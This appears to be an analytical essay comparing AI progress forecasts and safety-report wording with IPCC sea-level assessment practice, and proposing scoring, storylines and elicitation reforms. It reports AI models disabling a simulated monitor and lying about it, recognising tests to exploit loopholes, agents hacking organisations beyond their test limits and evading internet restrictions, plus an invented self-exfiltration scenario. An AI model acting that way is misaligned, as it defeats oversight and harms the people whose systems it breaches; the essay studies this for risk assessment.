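The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who have strong records in forecasting contests. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best score any AI system would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

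That score depends on very few problems. A reader commented under the institute's article that the set has 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so each problem counts for almost 7 percentage points. The problems also change over time, and because the forecast is about the best score, an easy set can raise the result but a hard one cannot lower it. The same reader noted that earlier models had together already solved three of the 15. Still, a score of 14% would have meant solving about two problems, and GPT-5.2 alone solved five.

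The institute had found the same tendency before, when experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three other tests. Its panel also forecast the length of tasks that AI systems would complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The forecast was 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, and by May of that year the research organisation METR had already measured 3.1 hours.

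These misses matter to the safety report because its February 2026 edition includes forecasts made with the institute. Bengio and colleagues' own descriptions of AI also went out of date quickly. In October 2025, the first update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best model solved none of the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems without external tools. In February the panel wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. METR's figure for May is six times as long, although METR had revised its set of tasks in the meantime and "reliably" may not mean exactly 80%. Because the panel was describing the systems of the time, these gaps don't show that it leaned towards low numbers.

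### Forecasts that were too high

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over programming and then become superintelligent during 2027. Its co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the overall timeline was close to the lead author's median expectation when they began writing. Comparing the scenario with events is therefore a reasonable test of what the lead author expected then.

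The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the quantitative measures in the group's AI 2027 scenario had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would be 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than predicted, and most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

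The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less important than what AI can do. That choice is defensible, and it makes the scenario look less accurate. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the leap to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, or by mid-2030 if computing power and staff grow more slowly, as the group expects. On this reckoning, the scenario was too fast by a few years at most.

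A larger survey gives a more mixed result. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a research group compared the predictions of 421 people with what happened by the end of 2025:

| Question | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
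| Professional hacking contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were close on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best score stood at 66.3%, but that score was later corrected to 72.6%, which makes the miss larger than the one on SWE-bench. Flaws in SWE-bench may explain part of the shortfall on that test. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that many of the problems models kept failing had faulty checks that reject correct solutions.

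Most of these people were already worried about AI. Three-quarters of them saw a more than 10% chance that machines able to outdo people at every task would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction. The group still underestimated revenue by almost half. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had made similar errors, with benchmark forecasts somewhat too high and a revenue forecast much too low. The group did overestimate how much the public would worry.

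Some individuals overshot by far more. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of old forecasts and their results, grades his prediction as mostly false. Such a prediction is poor evidence about experts in general, because people collect predictions like this for their boldness.

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the expected date for "weakly general AI" on the forecasting site Metaculus moved back 16 months, from April 2027 to August 2028. Some of that delay would be expected even from perfect forecasters. If an event has the same chance of happening every month, each month without it pushes the median date back by a month. The median was 20 months away in August 2025, so if forecasters had learned nothing else, it would still have been 20 months away in July 2026, putting it in March 2028. The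 actual date was five months later than that, so forecasters had become slightly less optimistic about the pace of progress, but by much less than the 16-month shift suggests.

### How the wording on risk changed

The earliest version of the safety report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), listed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as risks that "could emerge". In the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published that January, experts disagreed over whether such dangers were decades away or might arrive within a few years. Updates followed in October and November, and the second full edition in February 2026. The October and February texts are close enough in subject to compare:

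| Hazard | October 2025 | February 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | AI could soon help people develop them; evidence limited and contested | Studies suggest AI helps substantially more than the internet alone; larger studies needed | More severe |
| Cyberattacks | Criminal and state-linked groups use AI; full attacks still need human guidance | AI finds flaws better than a year earlier; more reports of real attacks | Slightly more severe |
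| Evading tests | A few laboratory studies show models recognising tests | Models regularly recognise tests and exploit loopholes | More severe |
| Ordinary errors | Frequent on realistic tasks | Many kinds less common; complex tasks still go wrong | Less severe |

The change on biological weapons, from "could soon" to "can", came partly from wording. Both texts cite a study in which a model solved problems with virology procedures better than 94% of the experts tested. The February edition adds a study in which people with AI did much better than people with only the internet on harmless tasks that stand in for acquiring a weapon. That study seems to come from Anthropic's document on its model Claude Opus 4, which the October authors had already cited, so the evidence had grown less than the new wording suggests. The February authors still called the evidence of real-world help "mixed".

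One finding about cyberattacks sounded more alarming in the second of two texts by Bengio and colleagues. In October, they wrote that an AI system in a US government competition had found 77% of "synthetic" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that the organisers had made for the test. In the February summary, they wrote that an agent had identified 77% of "the vulnerabilities present in real software", which a reader could take to mean that AI finds three-quarters of all the flaws in ordinary programs. The omission of "synthetic" probably came from shortening the text. In both texts, they left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

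The authors did not change their view of how likely a loss of control is. In February 2026 they still wrote that experts disagreed greatly, with some considering it implausible and others taking seriously the possibility that it could lead to human extinction. But they reported that models had improved at several of the abilities a loss of control would require, including planning, undermining oversight and telling when someone is testing them.

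The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) was mostly about safeguards. It reported that a common attack, in which someone feeds a model text designed to get round its safeguards, was succeeding less often, though attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

In climate science, repeated upward revisions can suggest that earlier estimates were too low. In AI they are weaker evidence, because the systems themselves changed between editions, and an earlier, milder assessment may have been accurate when it was written. To show that the January 2025 edition tended to be too mild, one would need a prediction in it about early 2026 that proved too low, but it mostly described the present and left the future open.

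Upward revisions for three serious hazards are also weak evidence. If the revisions were independent and each equally likely to go up or down, all three would go up one time in eight. But they are not independent, since the same improvements in reasoning and autonomy lie behind all of them. The October assessment also deliberately focused on subjects with substantial new evidence, which leaves out hazards where little had changed.

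### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In February 2026 most of the evidence that AI agents might defy their developers came from laboratories. Bengio and colleagues described an experiment in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Bengio and colleagues also warned that an agent can do harm before anyone can step in, and that errors can spread when several agents work together, though they noted little evidence of such failures among groups of agents in systems already in use.

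Between July and September, developers disclosed several incidents that affected real computers. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured security tests. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent had got around the limits on its internet access during training.

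Anyone who used the February edition to anticipate the rest of the year would have been too relaxed. It described the right mechanisms but gave no indication that such incidents might be only months away. It is still accurate as an account of the evidence at the end of 2025, however, because the incidents came later and involved newer models. Its statement that current systems could not cause a loss of control also remains correct under its own narrow definition of the term, because OpenAI contained its agents.

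The incidents don't clearly prove the most alarming view either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the three organisations had been assigned to hack as part of tests, and they went beyond the limits of those assignments. That is a serious failure, but it differs from an agent hacking when its user has asked it to do the accounts. It is also unclear how much of the apparent rise in incidents comes from developers looking harder and disclosing more.

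### Biological weapons and the novices in the laboratory

The fear about biological weapons has had one fairly direct test. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, or about four people compared with five if the groups were roughly equal in size.

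This result counts against the more confident claims. Beginners did not become competent laboratory workers with help from a model that answers virology questions better than most experts. The February edition's phrase about "substantially more" assistance looks too strong if applied to hands-on work. Bengio and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, reporting that some experts said novices would still find it very challenging to obtain equipment and materials and carry out complex procedures.

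But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose AI doubled a novice's chance of finishing, from 6.6% to 13.2%. With about 76 people in each group, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the difference less than one time in three. The results make a very large benefit from those models unlikely but don't rule out a moderate one. They also provide little evidence about newer models, or about people who already have some training.

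Companies sometimes raise their risk ratings just to be careful, which affects how earlier forecasts should be scored. Epoch AI said its forecasters had underestimated biological risk, because they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", and OpenAI did so. The AI Futures Project graded its prediction about biological weapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their levels. But OpenAI treated its models as "high" as a precaution, without definitive evidence that they could help novices. Both groups scored a company's caution as if it were a measurement of danger. Also, an event with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten, so one occurrence is little evidence that the forecast was too low.

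### What experts say when asked separately

Panels that have to agree on a text might write milder assessments than their members would individually. The best available comparison is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Queensland and elsewhere. In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

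Assuming no new measures by governments and companies, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts instead assumed cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, their estimates stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. The executive summary of the February safety report contains no such probabilities, and at first sight this contrast seems to strongly support the least-drama hypothesis.

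The survey's results depend heavily on its definition of "catastrophic", which covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy or privacy. The financial threshold is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, which is over $100 trillion. A hazard can therefore count as catastrophic without killing anyone, which helps explain why the estimates for environmental harm and inequality stayed above 10% even with precautions. Saeri and colleagues had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some AI risks already seemed to cause more damage than that every year.

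They contrast their results with those of forecasting tournaments, which set the threshold at about 800 million deaths and produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The gap between 20% and 0.35% comes partly from the definition and partly from who was asked, but nobody can say how much each contributes. Other research has found that specialists give considerably higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

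The choice of participants may have raised the figures too. The researchers invited people from their own database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached professional networks and let experts nominate themselves through a public form. Of the 826 invitations they could track, 163 (20%) led to a completed survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer may be more worried than other experts. Participants also rated only risks in their own field, where they may be especially concerned.

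The published figures are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. If nine experts said 5% and a tenth said 80%, the average would be 12.5%. The researchers did not ask for a combined estimate, and the 18 risks should not be added together. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely. If they were mostly different routes to the same event, the chance of that event could be little more than the largest single risk, about 22%.

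MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, states near the top that 18 of the 24 risk areas "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The next sentence attributes the figure to experts, but the headline is still stronger than the paper, which states that the numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Some climate summaries also seem to be stronger than the studies behind them.

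At least six people, including Stephen Casper and Malcolm Murray, helped write both the safety report and the survey, and many of the survey's writers also took part in it as experts. Because the survey was anonymous, it is unknown whether the people who worked on both gave high probabilities in private and then signed a milder public text. Many other participants had no role in the safety report. The survey does show that a large group of specialists was willing to give numbers for severe outcomes when asked. The panel therefore chose to leave such numbers out of its summary, and their absence doesn't mean that experts have no estimates.

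### How little the record can prove

The capability forecasts are not direct evidence of how a panel assesses risk, because they came from surveys, a website and a group of scenario writers. The people who underestimated programming scores were not assessing danger. The UN panel has even less of a record, with one preliminary report, some short briefs and no full editions to compare.

If the panels gave probabilities, their assessments would be easier to check, but not soon. A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk, as they are for the collapse of an ice sheet. If one panel puts the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% and another puts it at 1%, five years without one would favour the second panel only slightly, because the first gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence for the first panel, but it would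 come too late to help anyone decide whether to believe the warning.

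## How can an assessment correct for understatement?

A panel can find out whether it has been too mild before a disaster happens. Climate scientists have tried or proposed several changes to how panels collect judgements, word them and check them afterwards. An AI panel could copy most of these with little effort, but a recent episode in Antarctic research shows how a correction can go too far.

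### A separate place for the worst cases

In its 2021 report, the IPCC limited its main sea-level range to processes it could project with at least medium confidence, and showed more extreme possibilities separately, as a dashed curve on the sea-level graph. In *Summary for Policymakers*, Allan, Arias and colleagues give a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 m by 2100 under very high emissions. They cannot rule out a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150, though they have low confidence in those figures.

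The IPCC's sea-level specialists had seen earlier warnings fail to reach planners. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, examined five regional assessments that had used the IPCC's 2013 figures without help from an IPCC author. The IPCC meant its likely range to have about a two-thirds chance of containing the true rise. Four of the five regional teams took the chance to be 90%, and none read it as intended. Four teams considered extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one gave the IPCC's warning as the reason. In 2021 the IPCC therefore put the low-confidence figures alongside the other figures in the main tables of the chapter and the Technical Summary.

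The IPCC used four sets of ice-sheet projections to build the wider range. Two pooled the results of many models, one came from a single model in which ice cliffs collapse, and one came from experts' judgement. The main range used only the first two sets. The wider range runs from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd percentile among all four. If one method gives 40 to 80 cm and another gives 50 to 130 cm, this rule gives 40 to 130 cm. Under the same rule, the invented panel, which published only the 50 to 70 cm on which its three members agreed, would have had to publish 30 to 160 cm.

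Stefan Rahmstorf welcomed the change on RealClimate (2021), and some planners have adopted it. The official US scenarios range from 0.3 to 2.0 m of sea level rise by 2100 and draw on both the medium-confidence and low-confidence projections, according to the US government page *IPCC AR6 Sea Level Projections*. NZ SeaRise's *Shared socioeconomic pathways* offers both kinds to planners in New Zealand.

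The qualifications can still get lost. NZ SeaRise quotes the IPCC as saying that 2 m by 2100 "cannot be ruled out", which leaves out "approaching" and the condition that emissions are very high. This makes the threat look slightly larger, whereas in 2007 readers dropped a warning and made it look smaller. Maryland's scientists had feared that readers of a single table would trust all its projections equally, so they put the higher-confidence ones in a table and the more extreme ones in the text below.

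The IPCC calls such outcomes "low-likelihood, high-impact". Its definition includes outcomes whose probability is not well known, and Kopp and colleagues explain that this is the part relevant to the ice sheets. But a reader who sees "low-likelihood" will probably think that scientists have calculated a small probability. The dashed curve follows the 83rd percentile of the wider range, so it isn't a worst case. Kopp and colleagues, who have all worked on IPCC reports, say that researchers still need to test whether the new presentation leads to better planning.

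An AI panel could use the same layout without percentiles. The International AI Safety Report states that current systems lack the capabilities for a loss of control. Beside that statement, it could list what testers have been unable to rule out, and note how confident its writers are in each.

### Asking experts one at a time

Structured expert judgement collects probabilities from experts separately and combines them by a stated rule. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues used it in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019) with 22 ice-sheet specialists, who attended two-day workshops in Washington or near London in early 2018. The experts discussed the questions together and then answered alone. For each quantity they gave a middle value, a low value that the true figure had a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 5% chance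 of exceeding.

The organisers began with 16 test questions whose true answers they could check. If an expert judges uncertainty well, the true answer should exceed their high value about once in 20 questions, or roughly once in this test. Experts who repeatedly missed lost weight in the final result, however eminent they were. Among those who passed, narrower ranges earned more weight, because a very wide range can contain the true answer without being informative. Only eight of the 22 experts scored well enough to count. The best-performing combination would have used two, but the organisers chose a looser standard to include experts from both workshops.

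The experts then estimated snowfall, melting and ice flow for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. They also judged how often extremes would occur together, which can change the total a lot. If two processes each have a 5% chance of an extreme result, the chance that both are extreme is one in 400 if they are independent, but could be as high as one in 20 if the same warming drives both. Including such links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

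These are the results for 2100, in centimetres above the level in 2000:

| Warming by 2100 | Source of the rise | Median | 17th–83rd percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | Ice sheets only | 26 | 12–53 | 81 |
| 2 °C | All sources | 69 | 49–98 | 126 |
| 5 °C | Ice sheets only | 51 | 22–112 | 178 |
| 5 °C | All sources | 111 | 79–174 | 238 |

The IPCC's 2013 report estimated that ice sheets would add 6 to 35 cm to sea level under high emissions. When Bamber and colleagues converted their result to the IPCC's terms as closely as they could, the top of the range was 94 cm. Both upper figures are 83rd percentiles, so the choice of percentile can't explain the gap, but five years of new research might.

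An earlier round of the same exercise tests the least-drama hypothesis more fairly because it took place in 2012, before the IPCC published. For 3.5 °C of warming, the experts' median estimate of sea level rise from the ice sheets by 2100 was 29 cm, with a 95th percentile of 84 cm. The IPCC's median a year later was 19 cm, for a scenario with more warming. The experts, who answered separately, therefore expected more ice loss than the panel reported. They were few and were not the panel's own authors, but this is closer to a direct comparison than anything available for the 2007 report.

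The procedure removes the pressure to agree, but the experts can still share the same errors. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* points out that experts tend to be overconfident, and that it is hard to test their judgement about events nobody has observed. Someone who knows how fast Greenland lost ice last decade may have no special insight into how an ice sheet collapses. Bamber and colleagues think their high figures probably partly reflect new research on collapsing ice cliffs. Robert DeConto, who worked on that research, was one of the 22 experts.

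AI offers better material for test questions, because companies and researchers publish new test scores for AI systems, revenues and incident reports every month. The MIT-led survey of AI risks collected anonymous estimates from experts but averaged them without checking how well each person judged uncertainty. A panel could add that check, but it would still have to assume that people who predict AI test scores well can also judge the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody has shown.

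Even without test questions, a chair could ask every writer for a private estimate before drafting begins. The chair could then compare those estimates with the published text to see whether the group's wording was milder than its members' views.

### Following one bad outcome from start to finish

A storyline describes one possible chain of events without giving it a probability. In the IPCC's storyline for extreme sea-level rise, the world warms strongly and the floating ice shelves around Antarctica break up sooner than expected. The glaciers behind them retreat, tall ice cliffs begin to collapse, and Greenland also loses ice faster than projected. Together these changes could raise sea level more than a metre above the main projections by 2100.

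A storyline would have suited the 2007 assessment, because scientists knew that ice flow might speed up but could not say how likely that was. The assessment could have described the event and its consequences without giving odds. Planners can also use a storyline to decide what to watch for. If the ice shelves start to break up early, a city has a reason to begin raising its sea wall before the water arrives. British scientists gave similar reasons for including a high-end scenario in their 2009 national assessment, saying it could help people make contingency plans and decide what to monitor.

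The drawback is that adding detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. Suppose a storyline has four steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The chance of the whole chain is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. A reader who finds each step believable may find the ending believable too. The IPCC had the opposite problem. It described its storyline in a box in the sea-level chapter, but its summary gave readers little more than a labelled curve.

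Among the many existing stories about AI, *AI 2027* is close to a storyline, but it gives dates, and readers have judged it as a forecast. The safety report's three paths to 2030 describe the pace of AI rather than any particular harm. A storyline about loss of control would start with something that has happened, such as an agent getting round the limits on its internet access, and set out what else would have to go wrong before its developer could no longer stop it. Governments could then watch for each step.

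### Letting the disagreement show

In *Discerning Experts*, Oreskes, Oppenheimer and colleagues advise panels to publish disagreement instead of forcing a consensus. This can add useful detail, as it did at the 2018 ice-sheet workshops, where Bamber and colleagues asked the 22 experts why ice loss had sped up over the previous two decades. For Greenland, 18 thought outside causes such as a warming climate were largely or entirely responsible. For West Antarctica, seven favoured natural variation, seven favoured outside causes, and eight gave the two equal weight.

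All 22 experts could probably have signed a statement that both natural variation and climate change had contributed to the ice loss. That statement would have been accurate but would have hidden that the experts nearly agreed about one ice sheet and were evenly divided about the other.

Publishing disagreement can give officials the excuse for inaction that scientists fear, because a phrase such as "some experts disagree" can make one dissenter sound like half the field. Publishing the count helps, since a minister can see that 18 out of 22 is not an even split. But a count can also mislead if the panel does not represent the field, as may be true of AI panels.

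The safety report's writers could anonymously mark each main statement as too mild, about right or too strong, and the report could print the totals. This would take each writer perhaps an hour. It would also directly test the least-drama hypothesis, because if most of the writers consider their own text too mild, that is evidence of understatement regardless of what happens later.

### "Unlikely" or "a small probability"?

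IPCC authors use "unlikely" for any chance below 33%. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments, with 4,150 participants, on how people understand the word.

In one experiment, 481 UK residents looked at a graph showing how many climate models projected each amount of sea-level rise, then chose an amount to complete a sentence. When the sentence used the word "unlikely", 60% chose an amount that no model had projected, compared with 11% when it used "a small possibility". The probabilities participants assigned to the two phrases were too similar to explain this difference, averaging 24% for "unlikely" and 19% for "a small possibility". Most participants could read the graph correctly, and they were just as likely as the others to choose an amount that no model had projected.

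"Unlikely" also made scientists seem divided. Asked about a scientist who called a temperature rise unlikely, 48% thought that the scientist disagreed with colleagues, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". A larger experiment, with 802 people, compared four ways to describe the same IPCC forecast:

| Wording of the forecast | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | Readers who focused on it happening | Concern (scale of 1 to 4) |
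|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3 °C | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

The wording changed what people noticed and how much agreement they saw, but the differences in how worried they were (last column) are small enough to be chance. But a later experiment in the same series did find more concern when people read "a small probability". In Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, people in a role-playing exercise made more cautious decisions when they read positive wording.

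This way of correcting understatement is limited, because the effect on perceived agreement was weaker, or disappeared, when the forecast was more severe than people already expected. Those are the forecasts a panel most needs readers to take seriously. Juanchich and colleagues tested members of the British public, and they call for further research on whether policymakers and climate scientists react the same way.

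Still, the change has no drawback and does not exaggerate, because readers take both phrases to mean roughly the same probability. In the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025), Juanchich comments that a 20% chance of extreme sea-level rise is "not something communities can afford to ignore". The IPCC has not fully made this change in how it describes extremes. Its name for the most severe outcomes begins with "low-likelihood", and in the experiments "the likelihood is low" also led most people to think of reasons why an event would not happen. The studies did not test that label itself.

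AI panels that adopt defined terms for probability, as critics of the UN panel recommend, could copy the IPCC's definitions and avoid the word "unlikely". A panel that has a number should print it, because numbers did at least as well as the best wording. These steps don't help with risks that a panel has left out.

### Keeping score

Scientists have scored many old climate projections, usually on their own initiative and years after publication. Because they choose their own tests, they can disagree about which projection to score and what to compare it with. A panel can prevent much of this disagreement by specifying in advance, for every forecast, the quantity, the date, the source of the measurement and the assumptions about emissions.

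Enough forecasts would show whether a panel's errors lean in one direction. Suppose a panel publishes 30 ranges and gives each a two-thirds chance of containing the result. About 20 should contain it. If only 12 do, the ranges are too narrow. If 16 of the 18 misses are on the worse side, the panel has also understated the threats.

Scoring can give panellists a reason to be honest as well. One common method, the Brier score, gives a penalty for each forecast:

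penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Consider a panellist who believes an event has a 30% chance but is tempted to say 10%. By the panellist's own belief, the expected penalties are

saying 30%: 0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.21

saying 10%: 0.3 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.25

Panellists worsen their expected score if they report a figure lower or higher than the one they believe. Without a published score, the panellist whose reputation suffers three times as much from a false alarm as from a miss has good reason to stay silent. Publishing the score gives that person something to lose by understating the risk, if colleagues pay attention to the score.

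A panel could still improve its score by choosing easy questions, and scoring is little help in judging forecasts of disasters that may happen once or never. Scoring is more useful to an AI panel than to the IPCC, because AI forecasts can often be checked within months, while even ordinary climate forecasts take a decade or more. But AI tests change, so a forecast also needs a named person or body to settle disputes over the result.

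### Collapsing ice cliffs

The danger of overcorrection became clear after 2016, when DeConto and Pollard published projections that included a new way for Antarctica to lose ice, called marine ice cliff instability. If a floating ice shelf collapses, it may leave an ice cliff too tall to support its own weight. When that cliff breaks, the retreat could expose an even taller one, which would break in turn. Nobody has directly observed this process.

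The effect on the projections was large. *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms in a Simple Antarctic Ice Sheet* lists two averages from the 2016 study for Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise by 2100, 64 cm and 105 cm, depending on the sea level the researchers assumed for a warm period about three million years ago. The medians from three earlier studies in the same list were between 2 and 12 cm.

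The same team later lowered its estimates of Antarctica's contribution to sea level rise under high emissions, from as much as 1 m to about 0.35 m by 2100, and from more than 15 m to about 9 m by 2300, as described in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice* (Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024). Someone who believed that scientists always understate threats might have taken the earlier, higher figures as an overdue correction.

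Morlighem and colleagues then tested the idea on Thwaites Glacier, one of the most vulnerable in West Antarctica. The 2016 model had assumed that cliffs start to fail at 80 m above the water, but newer simulations of how ice breaks put the threshold at 135 m. The team used the newer figure in three ice-sheet models, removed the glacier's entire ice shelf at once, and simulated the next century. The cliff did not retreat in any of the models. Without the shelf, the glacier sped up and stretched, which thinned the ice behind the cliff and kept the cliff from growing. The team next forced the glacier back into deeper ground for 50 years and removed the shelf again. The cliff retreated slightly and then stopped. The ice would have had to break off 25 times as fast to cause a runaway collapse.

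This finding is not conclusive. The team calls its rule for cliff failure conservative, meaning that real cliffs might fail sooner, and it left out some of the ordinary ways icebergs break off. It also stresses that West Antarctica could still lose a great deal of ice if its glaciers retreat into deeper basins, even without any cliffs collapsing. But the highest projections depended on one unobserved process in one model, and the evidence for that process has weakened.

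California had meanwhile told planners with the least tolerance for risk to use a scenario based on an official US maximum of 2.5 m of sea level rise by 2100. After the IPCC's 2021 report, the US government lowered its top scenario to 2.0 m. Van de Wal and colleagues (2022) later put the high end at 1.6 m under very high emissions. These figures do not all represent the same percentile, so part of the decline may come from different definitions. Even so, a builder who planned for 2.5 m may have paid for more protection than the later estimates would justify.

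The IPCC kept ice cliffs out of its main range, so it could lower the dashed curve without changing the central projection. But the two extra sources behind that curve are not independent. One is a model with collapsing cliffs, and the other is the judgement of experts who had read the early research on such collapses and answered before the researchers revised their figures.

The ice sheets are still at risk. *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* (Stokes et al., 2025) reviewed several kinds of evidence and concluded that even the present warming of about 1.2 °C, if it lasted, would probably raise sea level by several metres over the coming centuries. That is much faster than the IPCC's 2021 estimate of 2 to 3 m over 2,000 years at 1.5 °C, in which the IPCC had low confidence. DeConto and Bamber are two of the paper's four authors, so it is not independent of the earlier debate.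 But it does not conflict with the work on Thwaites, which concerns one mechanism in one century. A panel could reasonably lower its estimate of cliff collapse by 2100 and strengthen its warning about the centuries after that.

### Why not simply add a margin?

Raising every estimate by a fixed percentage would be the simplest correction for any tendency to understate, but it would fail because past projections were off by different amounts. The IPCC's 2001 sea-level projection needed to be raised by about 80%. The same increase would have brought the 2013 projection, which was already close, to 7.2 mm a year, almost double the measured rate. It would also have made most of the temperature projections too high, since they needed no correction.

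AI forecasts differ in the same way. The forecasters who underestimated AI companies' revenue would have needed to raise their figure by 90% to get it right. Their forecast for a test of repairing software was already too high, and raising it by 90% would have put it at 167%, above the test's maximum score of 100%.

A panel should correct an estimate when it can identify the cause of the error, such as a process missing from the model. The agent incidents of 2026 might give an AI panel good reason to raise its estimates of what agents do when they get around their restrictions. Those incidents are no reason to raise its estimate of how much AI helps novices in a laboratory.

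### Rewriting one finding about AI

An invented example shows how the remedies could work together. Suppose ten members of an AI risk panel agree on this sentence: "AI agents are unlikely to escape their developers' control for long in the near future." They could replace it with the following:

| Part of the finding | Rewritten text |
|---|---|
| Central judgement | There is a 15% chance that, by 31 December 2027, a developer will confirm that one of its agents kept running outside its control for more than seven days. |
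| Individual probabilities | Members answered separately before any discussion: 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 40 and 60%. |
| Severe case, with no probability | An agent copies itself to rented computers, pays for them with stolen money, and hides so well that its developer cannot find every copy. Early signs would be agents that conceal their activity or rent computers without permission. |
| Date for scoring | In January 2028 the panel will publish the result. An outside investigator will settle any dispute. |

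All ten members could sign the original only because it was vague. The member who puts the chance at 60% might take "the near future" to mean the next three months, and the member who puts it at 2% might take it to mean the next five years. With a fixed date and a definition of seven days, they all answer the same question.

The list of individual answers also shows how much the result depends on the method of combining them. The middle value is 15% and the average is 20%. A panel that published only the level of risk every member accepted would report 2%. Some readers should act on any risk above 5%, as in the earlier example of a disaster twenty times as bad as a false alarm. For them, the most important fact may be that seven of the ten members gave answers above 5%.

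If the event happens, the central judgement gets a Brier penalty of 0.72 and the most worried member only 0.16. If it does not, the penalties are 0.02 and 0.36. One result is weak evidence of who judges risk well, so the panel would need a few dozen such questions, some due within three months. Because of how the question is worded, the panel would also wrongly record that nothing had happened if a developer lost control of an agent and kept quiet. Requiring companies to report incidents would inform the public and make the forecasts easier to score.

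The safety report's writers could make its three paths to 2030 checkable with little extra work. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, as the UN panel says, the tasks would become between 3.3 times (2^(12 ÷ 7)) and 8 times (2^(12 ÷ 4)) as long in a year. The report's writers could state what share of them expects each path, and agree to count growth below that range by the next edition as slowing and growth above it as acceleration. Readers would then learn each year which path AI was on, although they would still have to judge separately how dangerous that path was.
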